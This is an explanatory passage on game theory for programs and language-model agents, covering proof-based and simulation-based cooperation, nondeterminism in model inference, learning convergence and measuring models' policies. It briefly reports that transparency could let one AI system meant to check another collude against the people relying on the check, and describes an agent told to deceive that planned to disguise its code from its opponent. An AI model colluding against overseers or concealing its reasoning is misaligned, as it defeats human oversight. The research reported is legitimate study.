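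*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. The search always ends because there are only finitely many proofs of that length. When two copies meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches to fail.

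In fact both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, both searches find it and both copies cooperate, so P is true. The system can prove this from the copies' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the searches succeed.

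The usual form of Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that the two copies still cooperate when proof length is limited, provided the limit is high enough.

If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it, so it predictably avoids the payoff of 0 against every opponent. Other outcomes can be hard to guess. For example, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against a copy of itself, even though it sounds more generous than DupocBot. This is because the argument from Löb's theorem also applies when P is the statement that both copies defect.

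*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* collects surprises like this and ten open problems. DupocBot and the generous-sounding program each take only a few lines to write, but what happens when they play each other was an open question until Duclaux and colleagues settled it.

The drawback of this predictability is the search it requires. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are 50ᵏ texts of length k, so a program can't simply try them all unless k is very small. Cooper and colleagues raise a more serious problem for AI agents, which is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network.

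Duclaux and colleagues also study agents that can't see each other's code exactly. Each program receives a probability for every program its opponent might be running. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. They consider this a risk when one AI system is supposed to check another, because the two might cooperate against the people relying on the check.

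### Simulation that stops by chance

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) modifies the program that simulates its opponent so that two copies don't simulate each other forever. With a small probability ε, the modified program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Let d be the average number of nested runs when two copies meet. With probability ε there are none. With probability 1 − ε there is one run, and the simulated program is then in the same position as the first, so on average d more follow:

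d = (1 − ε)(1 + d), and therefore d = (1 − ε)/ε

The probability of at least n nested runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. For ε = 0.05, the average is 19 runs, and only about 0.6 per cent of games reach 100. Wherever the chain ends, the innermost program cooperates and the others copy it, so an observer can predict with certainty that both players will cooperate, but not how long they will take.

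To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent submits some other program that cooperates with probability q. Oesterheld's program runs that code with fresh random numbers, so it cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent's expected payoff is

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

An opponent that always cooperates (q = 1) gets 3. One that always defects (q = 0) gets 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 when ε is at most one half. But an opponent can also mix the two actions. Its payoff is concave in q, with slope 1 − 3ε at q = 1, so always cooperating is the best reply exactly when ε is at most one third. With ε = 0.4, for example, an opponent that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02.

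The same threshold applies to tit-for-tat in a repeated game that stops after each round with probability ε. When ε is above one third, an opponent does better by alternating between defection and cooperation than by cooperating every time. Oesterheld's program works like tit-for-tat in an imaginary repeated game, with the random exit as the opening round and each simulation as a look at the opponent's last move.

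The choice of ε involves a trade-off between computing time and the risk of exploitation.

| ε | Average nested runs between two copies | Program's payoff against always defect | Payoff of always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Oesterheld's program needs to run its opponent but doesn't need to analyze it, so the opponent can be a neural network. It also cooperates with some programs that work differently, such as one that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". If this proof-based program cooperates, Oesterheld's program does too, either by chance or by copying it, so the statement is true and easy to prove. Both programs therefore cooperate.

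*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) handles proofs about programs that use chance by treating the random numbers as an input. If ε is 1/32, for instance, five random bits decide whether the program exits. To prove that the program defects with probability at least 31/32 against an opponent that always defects, it is enough to check that it defects for 31 of the 32 possible strings of bits.

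One drawback is that the program also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. A bigger drawback is that with three players, the simulations can multiply forever if ε is below one half. Each program must simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one for any such ε.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs then finish with probability 1, but when ε is small their expected running time is still infinite, because the rare deep cases take so long. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so the expected time becomes finite if the programs store and reuse each result. Without a shared source of random numbers, no simulation-based programs can reach all the equilibria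 that Tennenholtz's programs can.

### Code written and read by language models

These programs were mostly of theoretical interest until language models could write and interpret code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models predict a program's behaviour from its text. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library. They asked the model whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

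The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6 per cent of the strategies. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it still got 84.2 per cent right, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Several models needed to reason in writing before answering. Mistral Small scored 79.7 per cent when it could reason first, but 40.2 per cent, worse than chance, when it had to answer at once.

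The accuracy figures are hard to judge because the results don't include a baseline that always gives the more common answer. Models did worse on the 85 strategies that involve chance, and some of those errors may be unavoidable. A strategy that defects at random in 10 per cent of rounds will play ten rounds without defecting about 35 per cent of the time, so the correct answer depends on which run was used to determine it.

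The question is also easier than the ones a player needs answered, because it doesn't cover how a strategy reacts to a defection. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running the code for ten rounds, which an observer with access to the code could also do. Reading the code is more useful for predicting how a program would treat untested opponents. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read code more accurately.

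In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs, without requiring an exact match. The two programs in each pair came from separate requests and could not agree on a text, so programs that demanded identical text would almost certainly have defected. Over ten games of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round of mutual cooperation. The comparison of code may not have caused this cooperation, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat.

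The main experiment had two agents, both based on the model Kimi-K2, rewrite their programs over ten stages. At each stage, an agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, and turned it into Python code. The two programs then played ten rounds, during which they could read each other's current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive when it was to their advantage. They ran each pairing ten times in the prisoner's dilemma and ten times in the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a small grid gain a point for any coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

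All three kinds of agent scored best against the cooperative ones but exploited them only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then computed which kinds would spread in a population if those with above-average scores became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, so forecasting the outcome would require knowing the starting mix as well as the scores.

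One deceptive agent in the Coin Game tried to predict its opponent's moves. It noted that the opponent's last program was deterministic and always headed for a coin by the same rule. It then wrote a program that calculated the opponent's next step for each move the agent could make and chose the move with the best result. It also planned to disguise this calculation as a simple rule in case the opponent read the code. The predictions depended on the opponent keeping its old rule.

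That assumption was risky, because the agents kept reacting to each other. GPT-4o classified the strategies, and after the first stage it judged only 9.9 per cent of them unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later, when the model did most of the adapting between stages. Each program was a fixed policy for the ten rounds it played, so an observer with both programs could have run them to forecast those rounds. To forecast the next stage, the observer would have had to predict what Kimi-K2 would write after reading the results, even though the model's weights never changed.

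## Why fixed weights do not give fixed behaviour

A fixed policy that learns from the history can act very differently late in a game than at the start. For example, a player might cooperate with probability (c + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of rounds played so far and c is the number in which the opponent cooperated. In round 1 this probability is one half. By round 50 it is 98 per cent if the opponent has always cooperated and 2 per cent if the opponent has always defected. Someone who saw only round 50 of each game would think the two players had different policies, although both use the same formula throughout.

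Rules that learn can also make long-run behaviour harder to predict. When two copies of this player meet, each becomes more cooperative whenever the other happens to cooperate. Early luck has a lasting effect because each round changes the fractions less than the one before. The two players' cooperation rates settle at the same level, but that level differs from game to game, with an average of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. An observer who knows the formula can work out this distribution but not the rate that a particular game will reach. By contrast, two memory-one players whose probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1 have the same long-run rate in every game.

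A language model with frozen weights can act differently even when the history is exactly the same.

### Sampling

The network gives every possible next token a score z, and the sampling procedure makes each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the choice is between two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.2. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. Measurements made at one temperature therefore don't apply at another.

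A high temperature doesn't make a model's choices evenly random. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play single rounds of rock-paper-scissors at a temperature of 1. In equilibrium, each player would choose each action a third of the time. Over seven versions of the prompt, with a hundred games each, the models chose rock 77 per cent of the time. A prompt that told them to choose randomly raised this to 90 per cent. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may randomise better.

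An observer who knows the frequencies can easily handle this kind of variation. If the two players draw independently, the frequencies that Vidler and Walsh report for each prompt imply an average tie rate of 64 per cent, which is also the rate observed. The frequencies come from the same games, so the match only confirms that the draws were close to independent.

### Different answers at temperature zero

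A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where no tokens are drawn at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to the way computers add numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

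A language model computes its score for each possible next token from long sums. Servers save time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep all parts of the chip busy. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. Splitting a sum differently changes how it is rounded, so the number of other requests slightly changes the scores, although their content does not. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so two runs on the same prompt can then continue differently.

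According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server generating text with a model gives exactly the same answers whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. An individual user can't control or see the other requests, so the result looks random to that user. The lab therefore rejects the explanation, held by many engineers, that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

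Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8 per cent of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

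Such differences have little room to develop when an agent answers with a single letter. An agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before it acts will often reason in different words each time, and an observer has to check whether its action changes too. Rounding may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mixed answers at temperature zero in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, but the experiment can't separate rounding from other causes inside the company's service.

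Engineers can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 answers in the Feynman test identical, but it also slows the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the deterministic software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. In its tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

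LMSYS also made sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the program generates all its random draws, and the same input with the same seed then gives the same answer. Two agents with fixed seeds would repeat their entire interaction. To forecast it this way, an observer has to run both agents in advance with the same seeds, hardware and software versions. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's online service usually can't do that.

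### Accumulated context and stored notes

In an ongoing interaction, an agent rarely receives the same input twice. Its context fills with past rounds, and the surrounding software determines how many of them the model can read. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with fifty agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.

The agents decided whether to join an activity, such as a conference, that becomes more valuable as more agents join. An agent that joins gets its own private value, between 0 and 49, plus a bonus for every participant, minus a price. The bonus was 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the version of the game. Before deciding, each agent forecast how many would join. Economic theory predicts the turnout that occurs if every agent expects it. At a price of 27.49 and a bonus of 0.25, this turnout is 30. The thirty agents with values of 20 or more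 join, and the agent with a value of 20 gains 20 + 30 × 0.25 − 27.49 = 0.01.

In the theory, the number of participants depends only on the current price, so a record of earlier rounds should not affect the agents' forecasts. In practice, seeing this record made a large difference to the GPT-5 agents' forecasts. The table gives the typical distance (the root mean squared error) between their forecasts and the theoretical number of participants. Without the record, this error was 6.7 for the small bonus and 14.0 for the large one.

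| Course of prices | Small bonus, last round only | Small bonus, longest record | Large bonus, last round only | Large bonus, longest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling steadily | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Zigzag, narrowing | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Zigzag, widening | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long record brought the forecasts closer to the theory in every case, most reliably when prices moved in one direction. A record of only one round often made them worse. With zigzag prices and the small bonus, it more than doubled the agents' errors compared with no record. Errors were larger with the large bonus partly because the theoretical number of participants is then more sensitive to price. A price change of 2.50 shifts that number by ten, while the same shift takes a change of 7.50 with the small bonus.

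The model and its instructions stayed the same throughout, so a forecaster would have needed to know how much of the past the software displayed and the pattern of price movements. The size of the effect per round is uncertain because Liu and colleagues say in one place that the longest record was six rounds and in another that it was thirteen.

Some agents also write notes for themselves and read them later, sometimes in a different session, and a note then becomes part of the agent's history like any other text it reads. Notes can make the effect of a chance event last. Suppose that after a single defection in round 3, a model is equally likely to write "the other player made a mistake" or "the other player can't be trusted". If the software deletes the early rounds to save space, the note is the model's only record of them in round 50, and its behaviour may depend on a random draw made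 47 rounds earlier. An observer who tests the agent with an empty notes file tests it on a different history from the one it will have in use.

### Learning to predict an opponent

The most important part of an agent's history is usually what the other agent has done. A model can respond to that history through in-context adaptation, which is a change in its behaviour caused by what it has read during the interaction, with its weights unchanged. If two agents adapt to each other, each is trying to learn about an opponent that is also changing, so it may seem that their play would never settle.

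Kang points out that an opponent that learns can still have a fixed policy. If its initial beliefs, its way of updating them and its way of choosing actions are all fixed at the start, together they determine the probability of each action after any history of play. Another player can try to learn this whole rule rather than just the opponent's recent behaviour.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in *Rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium* (1993) that players can learn to predict each other. In Kang's account, each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to its current beliefs. The crucial assumption is that these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that a player never gives zero probability to something that can happen in the game. Under this assumption, the players' forecasts become accurate and their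 play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium.

For example, a player might start with a 1 per cent probability that its opponent uses tit-for-tat and a 99 per cent probability that it tosses a coin each round. Both players then cooperate for ten rounds. A tit-for-tat opponent would certainly do this, but a coin-tossing one would do it only once in 1,024 times, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of tit-for-tat to 91 per cent. After twenty rounds of cooperation it is 99.99 per cent. If the player had started at exactly zero for tit-for-tat, no number of rounds would have raised the probability.

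The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. John Nachbar later proved that players often can't both hold beliefs broad enough to include each other's true strategies and play best replies after every possible history. Thomas Norman's 2022 paper *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, on which Kang builds, avoids much of this problem by requiring accurate forecasts and good replies only along the course the game actually takes.

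In Kang's extension to language models, the agent draws one possible opponent strategy at random from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to it. This replaces the assumption of exact best replies, which a model that samples its answers doesn't compute.

1. Because the true strategy is on the agent's list of candidates, its forecasts of the opponent's play become accurate as the game goes on.
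2. The expected loss from replying to one randomly drawn candidate is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. (Kang scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.) In the example above, this limit is 0.16 after ten rounds and 0.0002 after twenty.
3. If every agent forecasts accurately and replies almost optimally, none can gain much by changing its policy, so their play is close to a Nash equilibrium.

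Accurate forecasts are not enough for the second step. While both players cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same actions, so the agent cannot learn which one it faces, even though they call for different replies if someone defects. Kang therefore assumes that the agent ends up putting nearly all its belief on candidate strategies that would all give it the same payoff for any given plan it might follow next. Kang verifies this only for short lists of candidates that leave out such pairs, and a language model that could face any opponent has no such list.

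### Tests of the convergence result

Kang's experiments used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which each player prefers a different outcome, a promotion game between two sellers, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a seller who chooses a product's quality and a buyer who may refuse it. The model either answered directly, predicted the opponent's next move and then answered, or worked inside a program that followed the sampling method from the proof. Kang ran each combination twenty times for at least 200 rounds and scored rounds 190 to 200.

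In the first test, a round counted as a success if the actions matched either the single-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative pattern. All three methods scored 100 per cent in all five games, except that direct answering scored zero in the game about product quality. The test is lenient because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count as successes in the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer can't tell from a perfect score which of the two to expect.

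The second test counted only the cooperative pattern. The agents' prompt described the pattern and said that the opponent would probably follow it. The sampling method scored between 99.5 and 100 per cent, while the other two methods scored zero in every game. In a third test, the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations. The sampling method scored between 73 and 79 per cent on the cooperative pattern, and the other methods scored at most 15 per cent.

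Without the surrounding program, the same model never kept to the pattern in the second test, so these results give little reason to apply the theorem to a language model on its own.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied agents without such a program. In one of its games, two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2. An agent that bids x against a bid of y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. In the single-round equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, they each earn 0.9.

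When prompted to consider only the current round, the agents moved to the single-round equilibrium. When told there would be ten rounds and advised to bid low as a signal of cooperation, they lowered their bids together and approached the best joint result. When the prompt didn't include the number of rounds, they seemed to switch at random between short-sighted and long-sighted play, and their behaviour became unstable. These results are consistent with Kang's theorem, since cooperation can also be an equilibrium when a game repeats indefinitely. But an observer who expected the single-round equilibrium would have predicted the agents' behaviour correctly under the first prompt and not under the second.

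Yao and colleagues describe the agents' changing behaviour with a fixed formula. They assume that each agent cares about its own payoff and gives some weight to the payoffs of others. If the agents can observe each other's actions, this weight equals the share of rounds left, multiplied by a factor that shrinks after the opponent breaks cooperation. In a ten-round game where cooperation never breaks, the weight falls from 0.9 in round two to 0.1 in round ten, so the agents become steadily more selfish although the formula stays the same. Yao and colleagues based the formula on the models' written reasoning and fitted it to their actions, so it summarises these experiments and may not hold for other prompts or models.

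### When rational players cannot predict each other

Learning can also fail for players who reason perfectly. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies players who choose optimally given their predictions but don't know their opponents' payoffs. It proves that in some games such players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

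A prediction can make itself wrong, because the player acts on it and the opponent may change its behaviour after seeing the action. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the first player expects its opponent to play heads with a probability of 60 per cent, its best reply is to play heads for certain. An opponent who has worked this out plays tails for certain, so the true probability that it plays heads is zero. Foster and Young conclude that, in the games they consider, predicted and actual probabilities differ substantially in a positive fraction of all rounds, so the errors persist.

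This is compatible with the convergence results because their main assumption doesn't hold here. Kalai and Lehrer assume that players' beliefs allow for what their opponents will actually do. If a player doesn't know what its opponent wants, the range of possible strategies may be too wide for any beliefs to cover. Kang's third experiment also involves unknown payoffs, but each agent is uncertain only about its own, and the true values are among the candidates it considers.

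The impossibility result applies to language models only by analogy, because it assumes perfectly rational players and language models aren't perfectly rational. The theorem doesn't establish how often its feedback loop would arise between agents that reason imperfectly. It also concerns players who predict each other from their observed actions alone. An outside observer who knows both policies can compute the probabilities without changing them.

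### Chaotic learning

Even that observer may be unable to forecast the path if the rules are chaotic. A chaotic process involves no chance, but tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Suppose the observer measures a player's probability of choosing rock with an error of one in a million, and the error doubles every ten rounds. The error would be about one in a thousand after 100 rounds and about 1 after 200, which is as large as a probability can be, so the forecast would be worthless. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 100 rounds.

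Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer found behaviour of this kind in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002). Their players repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors and adjust their probabilities by a fixed rule. If xᵢ is the first player's probability of choosing action i, the rule is

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of action i − the player's average payoff)

where both payoffs are calculated against the opponent's current probabilities. The second player uses the same rule. Actions that do better than average become more common, and the opponent then shifts towards whatever beats them. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, while a tie gives the first player ε and the second player −ε. If ε is zero, the probabilities move in regular patterns. For other values, they can move chaotically, depending on where they start.

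The long-run averages remain predictable, even when an observer can't say which action either player will favour a thousand rounds from now. The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, and under the rule this keeps the product of all six probabilities constant. No probability can therefore shrink to zero. If one of a player's actions did better than another over the long run, the other's probability would shrink towards zero, so all of a player's actions must do equally well on average. This is possible only if each player uses each action a third of the time on average, which gives the first player an average payoff of ε/3 and the second −ε/3.

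This result, too, is only an analogy for language models, which don't adjust their choices by such an equation. When Vidler and Walsh had GPT-4o-mini play repeated rock-paper-scissors with the full record in view, the games settled into a stalemate. At ordinary temperatures, sampling would make the exact path unpredictable long before an error of one in a million had time to grow. The closest parallel is the Feynman test at temperature zero, where rounding differences produced 80 different texts. That test doesn't establish chaos, because it didn't measure whether small differences grow at a steady rate or matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely.

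## Measuring a language model's policy from its choices

To compute what two agents will do, an observer needs their policies. The observer usually has to estimate a language model's policy from its choices, because nobody can read it off the model's weights the way one reads a short program. They can describe a situation to the model and ask for its choice many times, or they can let the model play and infer its policy from its moves.

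### Asking about every situation

Pal and colleagues measured each model's strategy by prompting it for moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described the game in neutral words, with L for cooperation and R for defection, gave the result of the previous round, and required a single-letter answer. They prompted each model fifty times for the opening round and fifty times for each of the four possible previous outcomes to estimate the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy. Including variations on the prompt, they made about 40,000 calls.

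The table shows how many times out of fifty each model cooperated. As before, CD means that the model cooperated and the other player defected.

| Model | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
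| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models always continued mutual cooperation, but they reacted differently to a defection. A game between two of them might never show this difference. The questions also covered situations that might not come up in play, so an observer can use the answers to compute a result against any opponent.

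Pal and colleagues then checked whether each strategy is in equilibrium with a copy of itself. For a memory-one strategy, it is enough to test it against the 32 deterministic memory-one opponents. In an endless game, all five strategies passed. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's passed.

The other three failed narrowly. Claude's strategy responds to exploitation by defecting once and then cooperating again, so an opponent that always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5, and so on. In an endless game this averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game may stop, the early 5 counts for slightly more, and the average rises to 3.01. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. Gemini's strategy sometimes defects in the first round against a copy of itself, so it averages 2.96, while Claude's strategy would average 2.98 against Gemini's.

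### Changing the rules

A useful measurement of a policy should also help predict what the model will do when the rules change slightly. Large changes did affect the models' choices. When Pal and colleagues presented the game as a single round with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in fifty trials, Gemini cooperated in eight, and Llama cooperated in all fifty.

Smaller changes had less regular effects. One variation added a sentence giving the probability that the game would end after each round (0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5). Cooperation should become harder to sustain as this probability rises, since future punishment matters less. Claude used Forgiver every time, even though at 0.5 an opponent that always defects would average 3.67 against it, well above the 3 from mutual cooperation. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the stopping probability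 was only 0.01, and hardly changed at higher probabilities.

GPT-5 and Gemini came closest to what theory suggests. After exploiting the other player, GPT-5 cooperated in 43 of 50 trials when the stopping probability was 0.01, and in 9 of 50 when it was 0.5. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the probability rose. The exact figures for Gemini and GPT-4o are uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. For example, at a stopping probability of 0.01, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 34 per cent of trials according to one table and 82 per cent according to the other.

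In another variation, Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs to 10 each for mutual cooperation and x each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. They raised x from 0 to 10, which increases what a player gives up by cooperating. Claude kept to Forgiver up to x = 9, although Forgiver stops being an equilibrium once x is above 5. Beyond that point, an opponent that always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x, which is more than the 10 it would get from mutual cooperation.

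GPT-4o changed abruptly, cooperating after mutual defection 47 times out of 50 at x = 1 and only 5 times at x = 2. Llama's cooperation rose and fell as x increased. After the other player had exploited it, it cooperated 13 times at x = 2, 30 times at x = 3, 17 times at x = 4 and 5 times at x = 5. Interpolating between x = 2 and x = 4 would predict about 15 cooperations at x = 3, half the observed number. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

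### How much of the past the model sees

The five probabilities fully describe a model's policy only if the model would ignore everything before the previous round. To test this, Pal and colleagues also described the last two rounds, which gives 21 situations instead of five.

Claude's answers changed the most. When it saw only the previous round, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the other player. When it saw the previous two rounds, it never cooperated after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round. It cooperated after exploiting the other player only if the other player had exploited it in the earlier round.

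Against an opponent that always defects, the one-round version of Claude alternates between cooperation and defection, so the opponent averages 3 per round. The two-round version repeats a cycle of one cooperation and two defections, so the opponent gets 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33. The observer's forecast for the same model would therefore depend on how many rounds they put in the prompt.

The equilibrium results changed too. When the prompt showed two rounds and the stopping probability was negligible, the strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still in equilibrium with their own copies, but those of Gemini and Llama were not. But the two-round prompt, as printed in the paper, gives both players the same score for the latest round even if one exploited the other. This may be a misprint, but if the models received that text, some of their answers were based on wrong information.

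When the models saw only one past round, their choices still depended on whether it was called "the previous round" or "the first round" in the prompt. After mutual defection, Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 with "the previous round" and 4 times with "the first round". The same change in wording raised Llama's count from 28 to 50. In a real game, a model sees the round number or can count the rounds itself.

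Agents in real play usually see the whole record of earlier rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* showed 25 models the full record and calculated how often each cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 14 per cent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 22 per cent after a defection. In the one-round test, the same model had looked like a generous tit-for-tat player and almost always cooperated after its opponent did.

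It isn't clear which difference between the experiments caused this reversal. The 25-model study showed the models the full history, announced the number of rounds, sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of zero, and combined several kinds of cooperation game. It also randomized the letters for the two actions and their order, whereas L always meant cooperation in the one-round test. Whatever the cause, the one-round measurement would have poorly predicted Llama's play in the other experiment.

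A model may also change its behaviour partway through a long game. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 played a hundred rounds against an opponent that always defected. When the model could see all hundred rounds, it began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50. Questions about only the last one or two rounds would not have revealed this change.

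Pal and colleagues make only one small direct comparison between elicited policies and actual play, using two sets of games. In the ten-round games, only GPT-5 defected, and it did so in the known last round. Every model cooperated throughout a second set of fifteen games, in which the models were told that the game would last at least ten rounds.

This fits the elicited strategies fairly well, since they all continue mutual cooperation. But Gemini cooperated on all twelve of its opening moves in these games, which would happen about 9 per cent of the time if its true cooperation rate were 82 per cent, as in the one-round test. The games also don't test the rest of each policy, because no model had a defection to react to before the last round.

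### What fifty trials leave open

Even when a model cooperates in all fifty of fifty trials, a defection rate of around 6 per cent is hard to rule out. A model that defects 6 per cent of the time would still produce such a run with a probability of about 4.5 per cent (0.94⁵⁰).

GPT-4o's estimated strategy is grim trigger. If two copies play each other and each defects with a probability of 0.06 after mutual cooperation, both cooperate again with a probability of 0.94² ≈ 0.884. Mutual cooperation then lasts 1/(1 − 0.884) ≈ 8.6 rounds on average, after which both defect for good. Over a hundred rounds, each copy would average about 1.2 points per round instead of 3. If the true probability of defection is 0.001, mutual cooperation lasts about 500 rounds on average, but fifty trials are too few to distinguish this case from the first.

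To rule out a defection rate above r with 95 per cent confidence, an observer needs about 3/r trials without a defection. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, that is about 3,000 trials in each situation.

Errors in the estimates add up over a game. Suppose the observer knows each of two agents' probability of cooperating to within e after every history, and we run the real agents and the estimated ones side by side with the same random numbers.

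1. In each round, an agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and cooperates if the number is below its probability of cooperating.
2. A real agent and its estimated version act differently only if the number falls between their two probabilities, which happens with a probability of at most e.
3. For the two agents together, the probability of a difference in any one round is at most d = 2e.
4. Until a difference occurs, both runs have the same history, so the same limit applies in the next round.
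5. Over T rounds, the probability that the runs differ anywhere is therefore at most T × d.

The observer's forecast for any event in the game, such as cooperation in every round, is then wrong by at most T × d. If the observer knows each agent's probabilities to within 0.02, d is 0.04, and the forecast for a ten-round game is off by at most 0.4. At 25 rounds the limit reaches 1, which is uninformative because no probability forecast can be off by more than that. To keep the error below 0.1 over a hundred rounds, the observer would need to know each probability to within 0.0005. That would take about 6,000 trials per situation, even if the model gave the same answer every time.

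Grim trigger comes close to this worst case because a single unexpected defection changes everything that follows. Two win-stay lose-shift players soon recover from a mistake, so a small error in the estimates has little effect on their average payoff.

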